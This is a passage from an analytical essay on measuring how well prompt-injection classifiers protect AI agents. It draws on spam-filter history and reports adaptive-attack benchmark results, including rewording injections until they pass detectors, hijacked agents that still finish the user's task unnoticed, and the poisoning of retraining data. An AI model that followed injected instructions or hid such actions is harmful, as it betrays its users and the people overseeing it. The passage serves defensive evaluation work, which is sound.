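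A second, slower check can reduce most false alarms to a short delay. Suppose the office assistant sends each output that its classifier flags to a judge that takes 1.5 seconds, catches 98.6% of injections and flags 1% of harmless text. The judge would have to read about 10,100 outputs a day instead of a million. If the two made their errors independently, false alarms would fall from 9,999 to about 100 and real alarms only from 99 to 98, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. The company could then lower the first threshold, since a false alarm there would usually just delay an output by 1.5 seconds. In practice the errors will overlap, because a security bulletin that quotes an injection could easily fool both. Google used people as its second check, and only for popular pages, where a mistake would have done the most harm.

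The software can also ask the user whether to continue. Answering once takes a few seconds, but the burden grows with repetition. With the advertised classifier and no second check, somebody who gives the office assistant ten tasks a day would get about two false warnings a day. They would get a real one about every 50 days, after dismissing about a hundred false ones.

Whittaker and colleagues write that unnecessary warnings train users to ignore warnings, but they offer no experiment to support this. They cite a study that found Firefox's phishing warnings effective when they appeared. Firefox used Google's blacklist, which had few false alarms, so the finding is consistent with their claim, but it doesn't show how people respond after many false warnings.

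Still, the effect wouldn't have to be very strong to matter. PromptShield catches 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. If users heeded every warning at the 0.1% setting but fewer than 69% of the real ones at the 1% setting, the 0.1% setting would stop more attacks.

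## Test against an attacker who responds

Vendors usually measure detection rates on a fixed set of attacks. But an attacker can reword an injection that fails and send it again, as spammers did with their test accounts at Hotmail. A buyer therefore also needs to know how often an attacker would succeed within a given number of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks and fail after small changes to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, and most of the defences failed.

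### From one attempt to hundreds

Suppose each new version of an injection has a 1% chance of passing the classifier, whatever happened to the earlier versions. The chance that at least one version passes is:

chance of a success in n attempts = 1 − 0.99^n

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A classifier that stops 99% of attempts would therefore lose, more often than not, to somebody willing to make 100 of them.

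Real attempts aren't independent. Versions of the same text resemble each other, so whatever stopped one will probably stop the next. The attack may also never work on some targets. If the 1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99, then 300 attempts at any one task achieve no more than a single attempt. But attackers also learn from their failures, so the fiftieth version may have a far better chance than the first. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

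It also stops applying once the attacker has succeeded, because a text that passed can be sent again. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose an attacker needs 500 attempts to find an injection that gets past the office assistant's classifier and works on the agent, then emails it to 1,000 customers. That is half an attempt per customer. If the day's 100 injections are all copies of that email, the classifier catches none of them, although it would still score 99% on the vendor's test. (Some copies may fail anyway, because the agent doesn't behave identically every time.)

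### The rules of the test

The result depends on what the tester lets the attacker do, so the tester should set these rules before the test and publish them with the result. The rules for the office assistant are based on the earlier description of its attacker.

| Rule | Choice for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | How the classifier works, with a copy of it if the vendor offers one for download |
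| Feedback | Scores from that copy, and everything the agent does in a test account |
| Attempts | Up to 100 per task on the live system, with results recorded after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Threshold | The one the company will use, chosen beforehand on harmless tool outputs |
| Success | The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as forwarding a marked email to an outside address |

The last rule matters because getting past a classifier is easy if the attack doesn't have to work. An email with its injected instruction deleted passes every time. The measure should count both conditions:

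success within n attempts = tasks where one of the first n attempts passed the classifier and achieved its goal / all tasks attacked

The formula divides by tasks rather than attempts because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. Someone who sends 100 versions of an email and gets one through has stolen the confidential mail, even though 99% of the attempts failed. The number of tasks also limits how low a success rate the test can establish. If no attack succeeds in 100 tasks, the true success rate for that kind of attacker could still be about 3%.

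The tester should run the whole test again without the classifier, since the agent will resist some attacks by itself. The difference between the two runs is what the classifier adds.

Most published tests don't penalise failed attempts, but a company can. If the office assistant's operator closed an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt would have about a 10% chance of succeeding before the account was closed, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. But the attacker could open more accounts, or develop the attack mostly on a private copy of the classifier.

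### Seven browser agents and 64 attempts

Chen and colleagues, who collected the web injections behind BrowseSafe++, also built BrowseSafe-Adapt, a test of this kind. Each of its 1,024 tasks combines a web page, a user's request, an injection from the collection and the attacker's goal. The agent works in a closed environment with files, mail, messages and invented private data. The researchers define success before the first attempt, and a verifier checks the agent's answer, the state of the environment, or both.

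The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, one language model examines what the agent did and suggests why the attempt failed, and another revises the injection. The researchers then reset the environment and run the agent again. The revising model can change only the inserted passage, not the user's request or the rest of the page. The search ends when the attack succeeds or after 64 attempts.

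The third column below shows what 64 independent attempts would achieve if each had the original injection's chance of success. The last two columns split the measured results by whether the attacker wanted to change only the agent's answer or to change something in the environment, such as a file or setting.

| Agent | Original injection | 64 attempts, if independent | 64 attempts, measured | Answer only | Change to the environment |
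|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% | 97.00% | 91.41% |

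The original injections worked on 6 tasks against Kimi K2 and 21 against Claude Sonnet 5, but with 64 attempts, Kimi was the easiest of the seven agents to attack and Sonnet the hardest. A buyer who had seen only the results for the original injections would have preferred Kimi.

The independence formula's estimate is far too high for Sonnet and far too low for Kimi. Revising the injection evidently helped a great deal against Kimi. Against Sonnet, this attacker seems to have had almost no chance on many tasks, however often it tried. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against every other agent, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the task itself.

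Attacks that had to change something succeeded less often against every agent. This column is more relevant to the office assistant, where the main fear is that the agent will send or alter something. These attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time against four of the seven agents.

The attacker in this test could see which parts of the goal were still unmet and study what the agent had done, which an outsider could do only by testing on their own account. On the other hand, 64 attempts is not many for somebody with a valuable target.

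### The same search with a classifier in front

None of those seven results involves a classifier. A buyer also can't use a model's ability to detect injections to infer how well an agent built on it resists them. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out tasks on pages containing injections, and separately asked the same models to classify those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

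The researchers repeated the adaptive attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their own classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, checking every page before the agent read it. If the classifier flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and carried on with the task. The researchers kept the same tasks and search procedure.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the classifier | Success with it | Successes prevented |
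|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, so an ordinary test would have reported that it missed about one in 18. Within 64 attempts, the search found an injection that both passed the classifier and worked on the agent for 82.81% of the tasks. (On another 14 tasks, the attack succeeded even though the classifier had blocked the page. Some of these attacks were meant to disrupt the user's task.)

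The classifier did raise the average number of attempts the attacker needed from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. It was more useful against attacks that had to change something, where it lowered the success rate from 82.13% to 66.67%. But it also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on who is attacking. The classifier stops two thirds of the few attacks that would have worked when site owners paste in a template and never come back (the first row of the table), but one in ten when the attacker keeps trying. The victim might not notice that an attack succeeded, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

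Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only with Flash-Lite, one of the easiest agents to attack. The same classifier might add more protection in front of Sonnet 5, because an injection would have to pass the classifier and still be persuasive enough to work on a much more resistant agent. That is a guess, and a company would need to test its own combination of classifier and agent.

### Rewording can weaken an attack

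Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tried a much weaker attacker on two of the detectors that Liu had tested. A language model wrote four plain rewordings of each of 91 injections in BIPIA documents. For each detector, Biswas kept the rewording of each injection with the lowest score, then checked whether it still worked on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model asked to summarise the document.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
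|---|---|---|
| Original injections missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewordings missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Original injections that worked on the model | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Rewordings that worked on the model | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Rewordings that were missed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Fewer than one in five of the rewordings both got past detection and worked on the model. Both detectors look nearly useless after four rewordings if only the first two rows are considered, but the rewordings were also much less effective on the model.

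Rewording the injections raised the miss rates but lowered the attacker's overall success. In a larger test, Biswas found that injections the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. If that also holds for these 91, about 23% of the originals would have passed Prompt Guard and worked (0.593 × 0.385), and about 25% would have passed ProtectAI v2 and worked.

This happened because Biswas chose each rewording only by the detector's score. A sensible attacker would also test each rewording on the model, discard it if it no longer worked, and use the original if that already passed the detector. Biswas therefore treats the figures in the bottom row as a lower bound. BrowseSafe-Adapt does select for success on the agent, which is probably one reason its results are so much worse for the defender. Biswas's figures were also much higher for one type of attack, which made the model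 substitute emoji for words. All 13 of those injections worked originally, and nine of their rewordings passed ProtectAI v2 and still worked.

The thresholds make the detectors look better than they would in use. Biswas set them so that each detector flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, but at those settings ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of BIPIA's harmless documents and Prompt Guard flagged about 15%. With its threshold reset to flag 1% of those documents, ProtectAI v2 missed over 98% of the original injections, much as in Liu's test, so an attacker would have no reason to adapt to it.

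The missed attacks also tended to score very close to zero. A company that sent only borderline scores to a second check would therefore not have caught many of them.

Another of Biswas's experiments suggests that an evasion that works on one kind of detector may not work on another. A single change to the injections raised a prompted judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%, but lowered Prompt Guard's from 56% to 4% and ProtectAI v2's from 68% to 19%.

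### A competition with 839 participants

People may find attacks that an automated search misses. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email. The organisers told them how each defence worked and which stages each attempt had passed. Participants couldn't see the assistant's replies or its exact tool names, and they weren't penalised for failed attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the participant's email, the defence didn't flag it, and the assistant called its email tool with the right recipient and content.

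Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 emails submitted in the first phase did all of this, but the success rate is higher when counted by team. The middle column below gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded in one scenario, where the attack had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages over all scenarios and includes only teams that succeeded.

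| Defence | Working attacks caught in a later replay | Teams that succeeded | Mean submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |

TaskTracker is a linear probe, like Fomin's classifiers, but it compares the model's internal numbers before and after the model reads the outside text.

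In the replay, the judge caught 99.4% of the attacks that made the assistant call its tool, but nearly a third of the teams that tried to get past the judge succeeded. Both results can hold because the replay included attacks written for any of the defences, so most weren't designed to fool the judge. A team working on the judge could keep trying until one email got through.

The number of attempts varied widely. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of failures before the first success would be about equal to the mean. For the text classifier it was 426, nearly five times the mean of 89. Most successful teams must therefore have needed far fewer than 89 submissions, while a few needed many more. A buyer who reads that a defence "takes 89 attempts to break" could see it broken much sooner.

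As in Biswas's experiment, emails that avoided detection were less effective. The assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the detected submissions but 4% of the undetected ones. Some of that gap may come from participants who sent harmless or half-finished emails to see how the system would react.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. They later ran the first version of the text classifier on the working attacks from both phases, and its detection rate fell from 60.4% on the first phase's attacks to 42.5% on the second's. The judge's rate fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, and TaskTracker's rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. New attacks can therefore lower one detector's score while leaving another's almost unchanged. The organisers had changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change led participants to write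 the attacks they did.

The competition also gives some evidence that attackers can reuse successful attacks. Participants wrote their emails for GPT-4o-mini and an older open model, Phi-3. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the collection on other models without revising them. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time on GPT-5. These replays tested models rather than classifiers, so they don't show how often a text that passes one classifier would pass another.

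### Tests in which the attacks failed

Some developers report that their detectors perform well against attacks tailored to them. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained another linear probe and gave the attacker full access to it and to the agent's model. The attacker used an optimiser, a program that makes many small changes to a text and keeps those that help, to try to lower the probe's score and make the model give the attacker's answer at the same time. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds on 100 examples from each of four benchmarks. PIShield missed two of the 400 attacks, both on the same benchmark.

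Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two aims may conflict, because text that steers the model more strongly also gives the classifier more to detect. This is plausible, since both Biswas's rewordings and the undetected emails in LLMail-Inject lost some of their effect. But a weak search could also explain a low miss rate. The test used a single optimiser, weighted the two aims equally throughout, and stopped after 100 rounds. The paper doesn't report how many of the altered attacks worked on the model. It also doesn't report whether the same search could beat a weaker detector, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the detector was strong or the search was weak.

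Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from the one who compared fifteen detectors) provide something closer to that comparison in *RedVisor*. Their defence adds a component to the agent's model that writes an analysis of any suspicious passages, which the model reads before it answers. The researchers used an optimiser to search for attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These attacks succeeded between 65% and 78% of the time without a defence, and never with RedVisor. The optimiser was strong enough to get past two other defences, where the same attacks succeeded 42% to 58% of the time, even though those defences had held ordinary attacks to 16% or less.

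However, those attacks were optimised only against the underlying model, not RedVisor. PromptLocate, another detector in the same comparison, also reduced their success to zero on all three models. That suggests detectors could easily spot the optimised texts, so the kind of attack may explain the result as much as RedVisor does. Liu and colleagues also ran the optimiser against RedVisor's inspection step and report that RedVisor remained resilient.

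In both cases the developers tested their own defence. Chen and colleagues did the same with BrowseSafe-Guard, but their attacks mostly succeeded, and a working attack is good evidence no matter who found it. How much a failed search shows depends on how hard the searchers tried, and developers have less reason than outsiders to keep going once their defence looks good. Participants in LLMail-Inject were competing for a prize, and 44% of the teams that attacked TaskTracker in the scenario above succeeded. TaskTracker is a linear probe like PIShield, but it is a different detector, so this doesn't show that PIShield would fail too. It does suggest that 100 rounds of one optimiser is too little testing to tell whether it would.

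A vendor could make a low miss rate more convincing by paying outsiders for each successful attack, allowing several methods of attack, and running the same search on a detector with known weaknesses. If the attack success rate is still rising at the last attempt, the test allowed too few attempts. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the rate rose from 69.63% after 16 attempts to 84.18% after 64, so more attempts would probably have raised it further.

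### What system cards report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a document that describes its tests and known risks. Some now give injection results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports these figures from the card that Anthropic released in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
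| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8% would rise to 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that nothing this attacker tried worked on some of the test cases. The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts, so a persistent attacker would still have succeeded in more than half of the test cases.

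Results for the same model ranged from no successes to nearly four in five across the two settings. The office assistant works in a different setting, so neither result predicts how it would do.

Anthropic has also brought outsiders into its tests. One of its system cards has separate sections for external testing, adaptive attackers in different settings, and a live programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses. Another reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Such a ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker would need.

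Gray Swan also ran a public competition with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model tested.

These results cover models and any safeguards their makers add. A company that buys a separate classifier would need the vendor to publish the same kind of table, with and without the classifier, for an agent and tools similar to the company's own.

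## Keep the figure current after release

Even a demanding test measures a classifier only on the attacks and traffic of a particular month. The figures can go out of date while the classifier stays the same, because attackers change their methods, customers give the agent different work, and injections become more or less common. The table applies each change separately to the office assistant, which screens a million tool outputs a day with 99% detection and 1% false positives.

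| What changes | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 9,999 | 1 |
| New attacks cut detection to 50% | 50 | 9,999 | 50 |
| New harmless traffic raises false positives to 1.5% | 99 | 14,999 | 1 |
| Attackers send ten times as many injections | 990 | 9,990 | 10 |

If detection fell to 50%, fifty times as many injections would get through, but the daily number of alarms would drop only from 10,098 to 10,049. Normal daily variation would hide that drop. A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice because it adds thousands of alarms and users complain.

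False-positive rates drift over time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports on a malware detector whose threshold gave 0.1% false positives during its three-month training period. In two later months, the same threshold flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files. In the office assistant, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The detector's AUC never fell below 0.9986, so anyone who tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. With monthly retraining, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.2% in all but one month.

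Base rates can vary even more. Fawcett combined one person's spam with another's legitimate mail from 2002 and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from 67% to 99%. Base rates can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the filter. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, show a mailbox where spam dropped abruptly after McColo, a hosting company that many spammers relied on, was shut down.

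### How quickly spam filters aged

The organisers of TREC's spam track tested old and new filters on old and new mail, and found no material difference related to the age of the mail. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. These findings are consistent if the filters in the first comparison kept learning from each mailbox, as TREC's filters normally did, because fresh examples would have helped them keep up with quickly changing spam.

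If spam had been getting harder to detect, even an up-to-date filter should have done worse on newer mail. It didn't, which is some evidence that spammers were rotating among techniques rather than making progress. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the spammers weren't testing their messages against TREC's filters, as spammers did against Hotmail's.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack measured how a spam filter ages by training it on one month of Mr. X's mail and testing it on the most recent month. Its error (1 − AUC) was 0.02% when the training mail came from the month just before the test, and between 0.1% and 0.2% when the training mail was six or seven months old.

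They then replaced only the spam with recent examples and kept the old legitimate mail, which worked worse than using old mail for both. The filter had partly learned to tell old messages from new ones by clues such as dates and server names. Once the researchers removed these clues, mixing ages could help. A vendor that adds this month's injections to last year's harmless tool outputs could make the same mistake, and its classifier might become more likely to flag anything with a recent date.

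Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied a longer period in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, a free filter that includes hand-written rules, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Some spammers were probably reacting to the new rules. But developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so the rules would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer ever looked at them.

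SpamAssassin's 2007 release became more useful again in 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest this was because spammers had returned to tactics that the newest release detected poorly. Other tactics never went away, and illegal characters in subject lines became more common even after SpamAssassin began to detect them. So a vendor that replaces old attacks in its tests with new ones could miss the return of the old ones.

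### Hotmail's volunteers and the delay in phishing

Hotmail kept its filter current by asking more than 100,000 volunteers each day to label a message they had received as "spam" or "good". Microsoft could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. Because Hotmail asked about a particular message, it didn't have to wait for users to notice a mistake and complain.

Even a fast feedback loop starts only after an attack has begun, and phishing shows how much that delay can matter. Many phishing pages load images from the company they imitate, so that company can see in its own records when somebody opens the fake page. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used such records to time phishing attacks. The study, conducted with a large financial company, analysed a year of traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses.

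The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it nearly nine hours in, when 63% of the victims had already visited. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect.

Suppose a phishing page would deceive 1,000 people if nobody blocked it, and that they arrived on this timetable. A classifier that blocks the page after nine hours protects the last 370. If it does this for every phishing page, it detects 100% of pages but protects only 37% of victims:

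share of victims protected = share of pages eventually blocked × share of victims who would arrive after the block

The 37% is rough because Oest and colleagues counted people who were deceived despite any warnings. Without warnings, more victims would have arrived late, so a block would protect more people. Averages also obscure the largest attacks. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and some campaigns lasted as long as nine months, so late detection could still protect many people.

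An injection classifier screens text before it enters the agent's context, so this delay applies only to attacks it misses at first. Suppose somebody emails a new kind of injection to 1,000 customers of the office assistant on Monday, their agents read it within the hour, and the vendor retrains the classifier on Friday. On a test of that week's attacks, the new version may catch all 1,000 copies, although it protected nobody on Monday. The vendor should score each attack with the version that was running when the attack arrived.

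### When nobody reports the misses

People who receive spam can see what the filter missed and report it, but someone whose agent has been hijacked may see nothing wrong. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt test, agents usually completed the user's task even when an attack changed something else.

Users notice false alarms more easily than missed attacks because false alarms interrupt their work. An agent company may therefore hear many complaints about false alarms and almost none about misses. If it responds by raising the classifier's threshold, complaints and detection will both fall, but the drop in detection won't show up in user feedback.

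When labels are scarce, a classifier can label its own training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a simulation. The researchers collected 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request.

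A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, with labels supplied by the previous week's detector. These are the detection rates over the period at 0.1% false positives:

| Training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| First month only | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% |
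| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector recognised nearly all of this week's jailbreaks. Retraining barely helped when the researchers labelled only one week of data to start with and retrained monthly. The detector then caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at 0.3% false positives, compared with 95.5% without retraining.

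Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem. The weekly-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the working attacks from two automated methods that weren't in the data. Self-labelling could make this worse, because attacks the detector misses go into the next training set labelled as harmless.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. If a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the request in the prompt with other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks but was less accurate on ordinary ones.

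The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. About one in six of its prompts was a jailbreak, a much higher base rate than an office assistant's. At the assistant's base rate, even with a classifier that had 99% detection and 0.1% false positives, 91% of the outputs labelled as attacks would be false positives, so somebody would have to check them before retraining.

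### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

A vendor can also use software to generate new attacks instead of waiting for real ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and used the results to train agents to resist injections rather than to train a separate classifier. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

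The researchers trained copies of the agent on each collection and attacked them with three methods that neither collection contained. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with two ways of training. The last two columns give the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent.

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
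|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Copying correct actions | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying correct actions | 6 | 8 |

Zorz (2026) summarises the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* by noting that training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the differences is large. The two Llama collections were almost the same size, 1,783 attacks against 1,671, so comparing them is little help in judging the effect of a larger collection. For Qwen, where PISmith's collection was much bigger, the two training methods gave opposite results. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but weaker evidence that it makes the agent less safe.

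He and colleagues think the programs kept reusing a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. To check, they had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 even as it collected more attacks. A program rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60. A vendor that announces retraining on thousands of new injections should therefore also say how many techniques they represent.

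### Attackers can write the training data

Regular retraining gives attackers a way to change the classifier. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a filter that learns from word counts much as Graham's did. Their attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, and the filter's owner correctly labels it as spam. After retraining, the filter treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

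When the attacker wrote 1% of the training messages, about 100 in 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. Those messages had up to 90,000 words each, so a length limit would have stopped this version of the attack. A more focused attack targets a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who added 300 emails to 5,000 ordinary ones and guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

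Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence. Before adding a message to the training data, the defence trains a small filter with and without that message and compares the two versions' mistakes on known mail. In a small trial, this rejected every message of the broad attack and no ordinary spam. It didn't stop the focused attack, because that attack harms only an email that hasn't arrived yet.

An attacker targeting the office assistant could send obvious injections surrounded by the standard wording of a supplier's invoices. The classifier would flag them, and after retraining it might flag the real invoices too. If the company also trusted users' reports of false alarms, an attacker with a customer account could report real injections as harmless, which would train the classifier to pass them. Nelson and colleagues expected attacks with false labels to be more powerful, but didn't test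 them. The number of messages an attacker needs could also be very different for an injection classifier than for a spam filter. Limiting how many training examples can come from one sender or account would still be a sensible precaution.

### A monitoring routine

Reading a random sample of the outputs that the classifier passed will rarely turn up a miss. In the office assistant, only one of the 989,902 outputs passed each day contains an injection.

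| Actual detection rate | Misses per day | Unflagged outputs to read per miss found |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 990,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 99,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 19,800 |

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each output would need about 2,750 hours to find one miss at the advertised detection rate. Even if detection had fallen to 50%, a reviewer reading 1,000 outputs a day would find a miss only about once every 20 days. Reading a random sample therefore can't measure the detection rate, but it is still worth doing because it can reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to look for.

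A second detector can narrow the search. Suppose the company runs the slower judge from earlier, with 98.6% detection and 1% false positives, on everything the classifier passed. If the two make independent errors, reviewers who read only what the judge flags would read about 10,000 outputs per miss instead of 990,000. They could also start with outputs that the agent read just before doing something unusual, such as emailing an address for the first time. That finds only injections that worked, but those are the most urgent. For spam blogs, *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that can detect when its performance may be falling and retrain itself without manual labels.

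To measure detection, the company can plant its own injections in test accounts whose agents have no access to real data. If it plants 300 a month, it should see about three misses at 99% detection and 15 at 95%, enough to notice the difference. The planted injections should be newer than the classifier's training data and cover many techniques. The company should leave them out of its alarm statistics and training data, because 300 planted items would distort a count of 100 real injections a day. Planted injections measure detection only for techniques the company knows about, so it should add any new ones the reviewers find.

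The company should also store attacks and harmless outputs by month and test each version of the classifier on data from later months than its training data. *Time-Sensitive Sampling for Spam Filtering* (2004) found that randomly mixing old and new messages makes a filter look better than it will be on future mail, because the training set is more likely to contain messages similar to the test messages.

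Running the previous version on the same new month helps explain a decline. If the previous version does worse but the retrained one does as well as before, the attacks have changed and retraining has kept up. If both do worse, the new attacks may be harder to detect, or the retraining data may not cover them. The new version should also run on older months, in case it no longer catches attacks that could return.

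Every published rate should state when the test attacks were first seen and when the classifier's training data ends. For example, a report could say "96% detection at 0.8% false positives, on 300 injections of 25 kinds first seen in November 2026, by a classifier trained on data up to September". The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged went from missing one attack in 500 to missing one in 18 within nine months, so a rate that is several months old may no longer be accurate.

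## Decide what must hold when the classifier misses

Even a classifier with a recently measured detection rate will miss some attacks, so a company has to decide in advance what happens then. Email providers have dealt with misses for decades. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that, according to Google, Gmail's defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At that rate, up to 15 million a day still get through. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) puts the number of Gmail users at more than 2.5 billion, which works out to about one missed message per person every five or six months. The true number of misses is probably higher, since Google can count only the ones it learns about.

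Most people can accept that. But the 99.9% figure is for all of Gmail's defences together, and a classifier that reads the text is only one of them.

### Defences that don't depend on the wording

Every email comes from a computer with an internet address, which is much harder to disguise than the text. Providers therefore share blacklists of addresses that have recently sent spam, and refuse mail from them without reading it.

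Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, observed this from the spammers' side. They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of those were already listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

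These are the results for Storm's pharmacy campaign:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Some of the early losses came from invalid addresses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of blacklists. The researchers also had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam at the server, while Gmail accepted much of it, then moved it to the junk folder. These results show that different combinations of defences can work well, though a single campaign isn't enough to tell which provider was better.

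Blacklists had weaknesses too. Spammers could rent newly infected computers, at one point for $3 a month each. Some sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before it was blacklisted. A legitimate sender who inherited a listed address could also lose mail.

### Checking who sent the message

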